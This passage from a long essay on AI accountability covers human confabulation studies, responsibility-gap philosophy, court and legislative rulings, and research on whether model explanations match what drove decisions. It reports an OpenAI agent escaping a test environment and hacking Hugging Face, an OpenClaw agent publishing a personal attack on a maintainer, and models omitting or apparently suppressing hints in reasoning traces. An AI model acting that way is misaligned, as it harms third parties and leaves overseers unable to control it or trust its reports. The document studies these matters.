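Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that people can give reasons for a choice they did not make. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at once in 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13 percent. Including trials where they said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26 percent. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations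 to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the ordinary ones. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted the original choice and not the photograph in their hands, so the explanations occasionally reflected something of the real decision.

Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Eftekharizadeh's planted answers put language models in much the same position.

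More recent work suggests that people can report how they make choices considerably more accurately than earlier studies implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, with each option described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy did worse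 than the participant, which is evidence against the idea that people merely guess about themselves as an outsider would. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

These findings can be reconciled. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and showed them every attribute. Nisbett and Wilson tested influences that people would not suspect. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study therefore tested whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves making it. *People confabulate with high confidence* suggests that people also make up reasons mainly when they had little to base the decision on. Participants in the stocking study had little to go on, because the four pairs were identical. A human claims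 handler could probably report accurately which policy terms mattered to a decision, but could easily miss the effect of having read an irritating letter just beforehand.

### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, used evidence of human opacity to argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard. Young (2022) reports a possible explanation from the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, which is that people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument but sets it out clearly:

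1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, the worry is a mistake.

The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some situations. One practical reason to ask more of machines is that they can often provide more. Dunne's insurer could correct the photo label, run her claim through the agent twenty times, and see whether the rejections stopped. It could not do that with a human claims handler, who would remember the case. Another reason is that one faulty agent may repeat the same error across thousands of claims. The engineering view therefore gives good reason to demand transparency from machines, even though its defenders often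 use the evidence about humans to excuse the lack of it.

Peters (2022) attacks the first premise in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. Peters accepts that people often invent reasons after the fact, but points out that giving a reason also commits the speaker to acting consistently with it. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, colleagues will call her inconsistent. She has learned since childhood to avoid such criticism, so she starts to treat experience as decisive. The reason she gave can therefore influence her later decisions even if it did not cause the first one. Philosophers call this mindshaping, because describing one's own mind helps shape it.

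Follow-up studies of choice blindness support Peters. Participants who saw the same faces again tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In a study of political opinions, false feedback about people's own answers shifted their views, and the shift was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

Peters contrasts this with explanation programs, which analyse a decision-making system from outside and don't influence it. A system might predict reoffending from ethnicity while its explanation program cites age, because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation would stay wrong until a programmer noticed. A judge who cited age, by contrast, might start deciding by age. People hearing a machine's reasons may assume the same commitment exists, and trust the machine more than they should.

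Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent for this reason, and acknowledges that no study had compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. Part of the evidence is that people rarely accuse each other of inconsistency, but this is weak support when outsiders see few of the decisions. Someone whose claim Cigna denied, for example, would see one decision and couldn't compare it with the others. Committing to a reason also doesn't correct a false explanation of an earlier decision. The participants who kept choosing the substituted face had become consistent, but their account of the original choice was still false. Dunne wants to know why the insurer rejected *her* claim, and a handler who sincerely resolved to apply the invented reason to everyone else would make things worse.

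Peters wrote about explanation programs before chat models that explain themselves were widely used. A chat model's stated reason can influence the rest of that conversation, but normally not the next one. Developers could extend the effect by storing each stated reason and checking later decisions against it. The living-room agent already has a simple version of this feedback, since the fault it names determines what it protects next. Peters expected such feedback to defeat the purpose of a complex system, because forcing the system to follow a simple explanation would make it less accurate. But Peters grants only for the sake of argument that accuracy requires opacity, and an insurer might willingly accept slightly less accuracy for decisions that match their stated reasons. The lack of commitment seems to be a problem engineers could fix.

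### What the parts leave out

Regret is not among the four capabilities in the 2024 review. Harland and colleagues include it among their twelve components but admit that, after consulting a great deal of literature, they cannot say precisely what it consists of. Any remorse the living-room agent expresses comes from the template, and deleting those words would not change its later behaviour.

A defender of the functional view can reply that regret matters because of its effects. Guilt is unpleasant, so it discourages people from repeating a wrong, and visible guilt reassures the victim that the wrongdoer has a reason to change. Raising a system's threshold makes a repeat less likely without the unpleasantness, and a record of changed behaviour reassures the victim better than a show of contrition. This reply seems right for most dealings with an insurer. It does not help someone who wants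 the wrongdoer to mind what happened, because that person wants the regret itself rather than its effects.

Measurement can hide this difference. The review treats sincerity as how genuine an apology *seems* to the recipient, judged from cues such as eye contact and tone of voice, so a skilled liar could score well. The review also relies on a theory that people unconsciously apply the same social habits to computers as to each other. Magnus and colleagues cite this theory as a reason for concern, since it suggests that users may experience a chatbot's output as a real apology even if they would call it empty on reflection. The theory describes how users react, so it cannot show whether the machine has apologised.

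Social standing is even harder to build into an agent. According to the review, an agent is accountable if it understands and controls its actions. Engineers could test for both. But accountability is also a relation in which someone can demand an answer and impose consequences, and testing the agent alone can't establish that this relation exists. Repair also depends on more than the agent. An engineer could connect Dunne's agent to the payment system in an afternoon, but only the insurer can authorize it to reopen her claim, and the insurer would still owe her the money if the agent got it wrong again.

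## The case that people and institutions must answer

Supporters of a third view of the gaps think AI decisions should be handled much like those of a company, which can lose a lawsuit, pay damages and explain itself to a regulator without feeling anything. On this view, law and organisations settle who answers for a decision, so nobody first has to find out what a machine understands or feels.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) compare being accountable to being a company director. However much someone knows about business, they are a director only under rules that other people recognise. The paper uses public administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the press. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgment, and the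 actor may face consequences. Dunne's insurer easily fits this definition. Its AI agent doesn't fit, but the institutional view doesn't require it to.

In her 2018 essay *AI & Global Governance*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects the idea that AI is too complex for accountability. Banks and governments depend on human brains, which are harder to inspect than any program, yet societies have held these institutions to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why. Bryson wants software developers to log who wrote the code and which data it uses, document their tests before release, and monitor the system afterwards. They would be liable for any damage the system caused unless they could prove they had taken this care.

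Her example is the driverless car. After each fatal crash, she writes, the world knew within a week what the car had detected and why it had acted as it did. This is a favourable case, as she partly admits, because regulators watch the car industry closely. A language model's log records its input and output, but not why the input led to that output. For Dunne the log would still be enough, because it would contain the wrong photo label.

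Bryson also opposes making AI systems legal persons. Penalties deter people because people suffer when they lose money, status or freedom, and she argues that nobody can build a machine that would respond to such losses as a person does. She calls AI legal persons "the ultimate shell company" because a firm could run its riskiest business through an AI system with nothing to lose.

Pope Leo XIV similarly warned AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He added that many ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world needs institutions to put them into practice. His warning doesn't depend on the claim in his earlier encyclical that AI systems have no experiences, because a company could shift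 blame onto a machine with feelings as easily as onto one without.

### The responsibility gap

Bryson assumes that there is always some person or company that can fairly answer. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines make this assumption false. His argument has six steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose to act differently.
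2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. Learning machines upset this division. The programmer does not write the machine's behaviour line by line and cannot read it off the network's weights. If the machine also keeps learning in use, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and it will make mistakes because it learns by trial and error.
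4. Often the user cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast, has more information than the user, or operates where no expert is available.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
6. Machines will therefore cause some harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without a proper warning, but treats that as a separate issue.

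Today's language models fit the argument only in part. Nobody can work out their behaviour by inspecting their weights, but the weights normally stay fixed in use, so the insurer's agent had not become something its developer never tested. Dunne's insurer could also have supervised it. Matthias dismisses human checking as a solution because he is considering a cancer-detection program for rural areas with no pathologist. An insurer has claims handlers, and leaves them out of the process to save money. The rejection can also be traced to an ordinary cause, the photo label. It is hard to find a responsibility gap in Dunne's case.

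### Replies to Matthias

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Holding someone responsible can mean judging their character, demanding their reasons or imposing a sanction, and Tigard argues that these practices are flexible enough to cover new technology. He is right that a person who escapes one kind of responsibility may still bear another. For example, an engineer who deserves no blame for a failure can still owe the victim an explanation. But Matthias worried about fairness, and people can adapt these practices in ways that are unfair to the engineer.

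Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who believe in the gap to specify when it occurs and why it would matter. Unpredictability alone doesn't seem enough to create one, since people who knowingly take a risk are often responsible for the result. A computer science professor whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed said that if a dog bites you, you sue the owner. The owner couldn't have predicted that particular bite, but chose to keep the dog and knew that dogs bite. On this approach, the main issue is the sale of the lift, which Matthias set aside.

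Königs also doubts that gaps would be as harmful as pessimists fear. Matthias himself notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. This can compensate victims, but they may also want someone to admit fault.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, shrink the gap by looking for whoever allowed it to arise. They begin with a strict test, under which an agent is responsible for a harm only if it could have prevented the harm whatever later agents did. Suppose factories A and B each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg will kill the fish in a river. A decides first, and B knows what A has done.

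| A dumps | B dumps | Fish | Responsible for the deaths | Responsible for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Live | – | – |
| No | Yes | Die | B | – |
| Yes | No | Die | Nobody | A |
| Yes | Yes | Die | Nobody | A |

If each pair lists A's choice and then B's, with 1 for dumping and 0 for holding back, the responsibility gap is the set {(1, 0), (1, 1)}. A fails the strict test because B might have killed the fish anyway, and B fails it because the fish were doomed before B decided. But if A had held back, the fish would have died only if B dumped, and B would then have been responsible. A therefore has what Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility, or responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible.

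Adding more factories can open a second-order gap, which third-order responsibility may close, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that in a chain of *n* agents who each act once, somebody has responsibility of order *n* or lower if the harm was avoidable. They also prove that checking whether a given order is enough becomes computationally harder as the order rises.

An insurer that removes human reviewers from its denials is in a position like factory A's. It cannot guarantee that every denial will be correct, but it could have kept a reviewer who would have been responsible for any wrong denial they approved.

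The theorem doesn't fully answer Matthias's argument, however. The test depends only on what an agent could have done, not on what it could have known, while Matthias's idea of control includes knowledge. The agents in the chain may also be machines, so the theorem guarantees a responsible agent, but not necessarily a human one.

### What courts and legislatures have decided

Courts usually have to decide who pays, and they can do that without settling the philosophers' question of who deserves blame.

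The best-known example is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not allow claims after travel, and it refused the refund.

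Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, which people often repeat as the airline's own claim. He called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

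Rivers never learned what kind of chatbot it was, because Air Canada gave no information about it. He only needed to know what it had told the customer and whose website it was on. This is good evidence that a court can hold a company accountable without understanding its machine. The decision is a modest precedent, though, because it does not bind other courts and Air Canada might have had a better defence if it had produced the contract terms it relied on.

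California has ruled out an argument of this kind by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the signing of the underlying bill, AB 316, in October 2025. The law firm Baker Botts connects the provision to a 1979 warning from IBM that a computer cannot be held accountable. IBM concluded that a computer must therefore never make a management decision, whereas California lets computers make decisions and keeps the people behind them answerable.

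The bill's official analysis, the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), describes the measure as largely preemptive, because no court had yet tested the autonomy defence. In its example, a company skips recommended safety tests on its navigation software, and a car using the software accelerates at a closed road and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian would still have to prove that the company was careless and that this caused the injury, but the company could not avoid liability by blaming the software's "decision" to accelerate.

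TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and stop defendants from arguing about foreseeability. The final text makes that unlikely because it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer cannot defend itself in a Californian court by blaming the AI, but it can still make a version of Matthias's argument, that no careful developer would have foreseen the harm.

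The EU has gone further for certain kinds of harm. Under product liability law, an injured person must show that a product was defective but not that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains, takes account of products' digital features. It covers software and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It also covers the situation that troubled Matthias. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

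A lawyer at Clifford Chance told Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* (2024) that the rules aim to ensure there is "always a business within the EU that can be held liable". This closes the gap for compensation by requiring someone to pay, without claiming that they deserve blame. The rules are only now starting to apply. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the start date by a day, so the rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the old rules. The new rules wouldn't help Dunne, because they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for an unpaid insurance claim.

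### The duty to explain

Bovens's definition requires the actor both to explain itself and to face consequences, and European law has made part of that requirement enforceable. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit too weak. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a court found Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because it had not given the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved".

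The dispute over what such information must include went to the EU's highest court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the judgment of 27 February 2025, in which the court held that the customer must get an explanation good enough to let them understand and challenge the decision. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm, but must explain*, the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer, but does not have to publish its algorithm. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must still give that information to a court or authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

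The court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how much different personal data would have changed the result. That would suit Dunne well, because "With a correct photo label, we would have paid" is short, makes sense without any knowledge of neural networks, and tells her what to dispute. Her insurer could confirm it by correcting the label and running the claim again. It would be cheaper to send her whatever reason the agent generates, but that reason may not match what drove the decision, and an invented reason cannot describe the procedure the company actually applied.

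### California's suit against OpenAI

These laws mostly concern one company and one customer, but California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, involves hundreds of agents and a victim that was not a customer. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that no court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

OpenAI does not dispute that the attack happened. In July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the attack as evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

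The remaining claims are allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks, misled the public about its safeguards, and obstructed the state's investigation. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants court-ordered changes, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

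OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He added that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI also points to its published technical reports and to stronger safeguards since the attack.

OpenAI's description and the state's could both be accurate. Even if no human directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, it is possible that OpenAI should have expected something of the kind. The state blames the company for how it ran the tests, not for choosing the target, much as the owner of a dangerous dog answers for leaving the gate open. The case will therefore probably depend on whether the attack was foreseeable, a question AB 316 leaves open. If enough of the 80 alleged losses of control came before July, it would be hard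 for OpenAI to call this one unforeseeable. If most came later, they would be weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew when it ran the tests.

### Cases where nobody may answer

Criminal law is less adaptable than civil law because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an AI agent that carries out a lawful instruction by unlawful means and hires people online to do parts of the plan. A crime could then take place without anyone being guilty of it, because the user never intended a crime, each hired person sees only an errand that looks innocent, and the agent has no mind that a court would recognise as guilty.

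Krook's real example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Its replies included "That's very wise." English courts have treated very slight encouragement as enough to make a person an accomplice, so a human who wrote this would probably have been guilty. The judge found that the replies had contributed to the crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable or focus on the app maker's liability.

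Krook proposes strict liability for users who ignore commonly known risks, offences for those who deliberately bypass an AI system's safeguards, and liability for developers whose systems cause public harm. These proposals would give courts someone to prosecute, but partly by convicting people who meant no harm, the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid. Strict liability is easier to defend when the penalty is a payment rather than a criminal record.

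Nguyen and colleagues looked more broadly for conditions under which nobody can answer for an AI system. They searched an academic database, narrowed 472 results and some further references to 15 papers, and marked every passage that described such a condition. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with engineers, lawyers and researchers, which they had originally conducted for another project. The result is a list of 20 conditions in nine categories:

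| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | So many teams and companies contribute that no single one answers |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue, fine or imprison the party at the centre |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the builders have never heard of them |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to a particular decision |
| Moral incapacity | The supposed wrongdoer cannot understand or learn from a sanction |
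| Temporal rationalization | The system outpaces its human overseers, or changes after they have moved on |
| Accountability displacement | People shift the blame, defer to the machine, or are in charge only on paper |
| Ideological rationalization | People present AI as inevitable or too complex to govern |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Speed and profit come before accountability |

Finally, they applied the list to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent used a human-looking identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. About a quarter of the online comments that the maintainer saw took the agent's side.

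The incident exposes a practical weakness in the institutional view. A law that makes users liable does little to help a victim who cannot find the user. But OpenClaw is an extreme case, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, and Dunne's insurer would be easy to find.

Their main claim, that some arrangements make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort", is also weaker than it sounds, because they mean effort within an unchanged arrangement. They accept that people could remove most of the conditions by changing the arrangement, for example with clearer rules or penalties that exceed the gains from breaking the rules. The conditions they consider beyond reform concern punishing the AI system itself, and for those they suggest making people liable regardless of fault or not deploying the system. Bryson could accept almost all of this position.

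### The human who only signs

The most serious objection to the institutional view is that an organisation can name a responsible person without giving that person any control. Nguyen and colleagues call this nominal responsibility. It has the least support of their 20 conditions, with three passages in the papers and three in the interviews, although they warn that these counts do not measure how common a problem is.

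In November 2023, the estates of two policyholders sued UnitedHealth over a program called nH Predict. The program uses records of similar patients to predict how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The estates allege that the insurer used the predictions in place of doctors' judgment and pressed its staff to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. It says nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that its medical directors decide coverage according to the terms of the plan and the federal rules.

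In February 2025, the federal judge let the contract claims go ahead but dismissed the others because federal Medicare law overrides them. The plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to try to prove that an algorithm had made them instead, but he did not find that it had.

The plaintiffs also allege that the program is wrong 90 percent of the time, because patients who appeal usually win. That inference is unreliable because, by the plaintiffs' own estimate, only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest.

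If the main allegation is true, a patient would learn very little from a doctor's name on a denial, and the name could make things worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described how people in automated systems can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A reviewer who must follow the program, and who takes the blame when it is wrong, protects the company rather than the patient.

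Cost is another reason to expect nominal review. The more carefully a company reviews each of a machine's decisions, the less it saves by using the machine. Matthias went further and said that if a human expert could check every decision, nobody would need the machine, but that is too strong, since a machine can still save the expert time. The Cigna doctors' reviews cost little because they spent little time on each claim, which also made the reviews poor.

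Adding a person can have legal advantages too. The GDPR's special rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a company might hope to avoid them by having an employee approve each result. The EU Court of Justice limited this tactic in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. On this reasoning, whether the rules apply depends on how much influence the program has in practice, even if an employee signs off on the result.

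The same approach would help distinguish real review from nominal review. A regulator could ask an insurer how long its reviewers spend on a file, how often they overrule the program, and what happens to those who overrule it most. The regulator could also insert files with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. It could do all this without access to the program's code, but it would need records that, as Schwarcz complains, insurers mostly keep to themselves.

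Holding the company liable whether or not a human signed off partly answers the objection. Air Canada lost its case even though it had no human reviewer to blame. Liability for wrong decisions gives a company a reason to make its reviews effective, but only if enough victims come forward. Even with a screenshot, Moffatt spent more than a year pursuing 650 dollars. If very few policyholders appeal, an insurer may find it cheaper to pay those who do than to stop making the mistake.

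## Whether a model's explanations match what drove its decisions

Under European law, companies are already expected to describe the procedure they actually applied to a customer. To comply, Dunne's insurer would need a way to tell a true account of the decision from an invented one. Its AI agent can produce an account in seconds, and researchers have developed several ways to check such accounts. The results range from damning to mildly encouraging, largely because the tests measure different things.

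### A reason given afterwards

Suppose you ask a chatbot to pick a number from one to ten, keep it secret and reply only "done". A few messages later you ask which number it picked, and it answers seven. That answer doesn't show that the chatbot had already picked seven when it replied "done", for reasons Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*.

A model's state depends on its weights and the text so far. When a chatbot is asked to pick a number without revealing it and replies "done", the text at that point is the same in every run, so the state is the same too. If it then answers seven in one run and three in another, it can't have chosen either number earlier. The difference arose when the software picked a token for the answer. Even if the chatbot always answered seven, that would be little evidence of an earlier choice, because the question added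 new text and the answer came from the new state. Shkolnikov uses the term deferred commitment for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice or reason as evidence that it already existed.

Shkolnikov ran a version of the game with ten numbered options on two open models, and their answers were spread across the ten. When Shkolnikov wrote into the context that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability. So the models could stick to a secret choice when the context contained one, but they had not made one in the original game.

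The models' explanations also justified whichever option had been picked at random and added to the context. When Shkolnikov supplied both a choice and a reason for it at the start, the models later gave that reason.

In Dunne's case, unlike the guessing game, the decision had a real cause, the photo label, which was in the file before the agent decided. Shkolnikov's argument shows only that the agent's answer to "why?" is not a memory of deciding. The answer could still be correct, and experiments are needed to measure how often such answers are. The argument also suggests a simple precaution, which is to have the agent write down its reasons before it decides, so that it at least has a record to draw on when it explains the decision later. Models that produce a reasoning trace already do this, but the trace can leave out what drove the decision.

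### Planted hints

Researchers usually check a reasoning trace by planting a cause and seeing whether it appears in the trace. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably made the difference and should appear in a faithful trace. Eftekharizadeh's planted expert was a test of this kind, applied to explanations given after the answer.

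In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran the experiment that much later work copies. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they put biasing features into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models followed these cues but never mentioned them in their written reasoning.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic repeated the test on two models that did, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The reasoning traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader couldn't assume that a longer trace was more honest. Rewarding the models for correct answers raised these rates only modestly, and the improvement soon levelled off.

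Newer models can do much better. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open models and found rates from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Small differences between models mean little, though, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

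Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suspects that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of what is in the trace. In either case, a claims manager with access to the agent's trace might find the photo label there, but Dunne, who sees only the letter, could not.

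Agents get much of their information from tools, and this seems to make their traces less likely to disclose what influenced their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of which side the user favoured. They put this evidence, in identical wording, in either the user's message or a tool result. When an answer took the user's side, they checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor it.

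All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. An instruction to credit sources narrowed the tool-user gap in seven models, but sometimes only because they recorded it less often when the evidence came from the user. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Dunne's photo label is also a tool result, but it is a wrong fact rather than a political preference, so the finding applies to it only loosely.

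Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any account in words must leave out most of a computation that involves billions of numbers. They replaced each trace that had failed a hint test with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, and in one it changed 60 percent. The reasoning had therefore affected some of the answers, even though it never mentioned the hint.

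They also generated many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two others stayed below 50 percent. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or was a pattern of black squares beside an option.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove that the stated reasons played no part. But Dunne gets one explanation, not sixteen, and some omissions are too important to count as summarising. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which GPT-3.5, an old model, chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else,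 it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations mostly gave skills, personality and age as the reasons, and none gave gender as a reason in 100 trials of each version.

### Tracing the computation

A more direct check is to look inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from parts that respond to recognisable concepts, then traced which parts influenced which. They tested their findings by suppressing or swapping the corresponding activity in the original model.

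One example was the sum 36 + 59. The model worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the total, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other found only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

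The explanation was partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no carrying, and the explanation omitted the rough estimate, which the model relied on heavily. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text describing the school method, and learned to add through a separate process that didn't have to match it.

The researchers have good evidence that the last-digit path is real. The same part of the model was active when the model predicted the year in an academic citation, which it could calculate by adding the journal's volume number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

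Anthropic's plain-language summary *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when asked for the square root of 0.64, wrote out an intermediate step that the researchers also found inside the model. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Finding no trace is weaker evidence than finding a step, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

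That limit also makes tracing impractical for an insurer. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those successes. At the time, a person needed several hours to understand how the model processed a prompt of even a few dozen words, and a claim file can contain thousands.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether reading a model's explanation makes someone better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case, as it should if the explanation reveals how the model decides. They also wanted a test that would keep working as models improve, because newer models fall for planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to measure in tests that rely on them.

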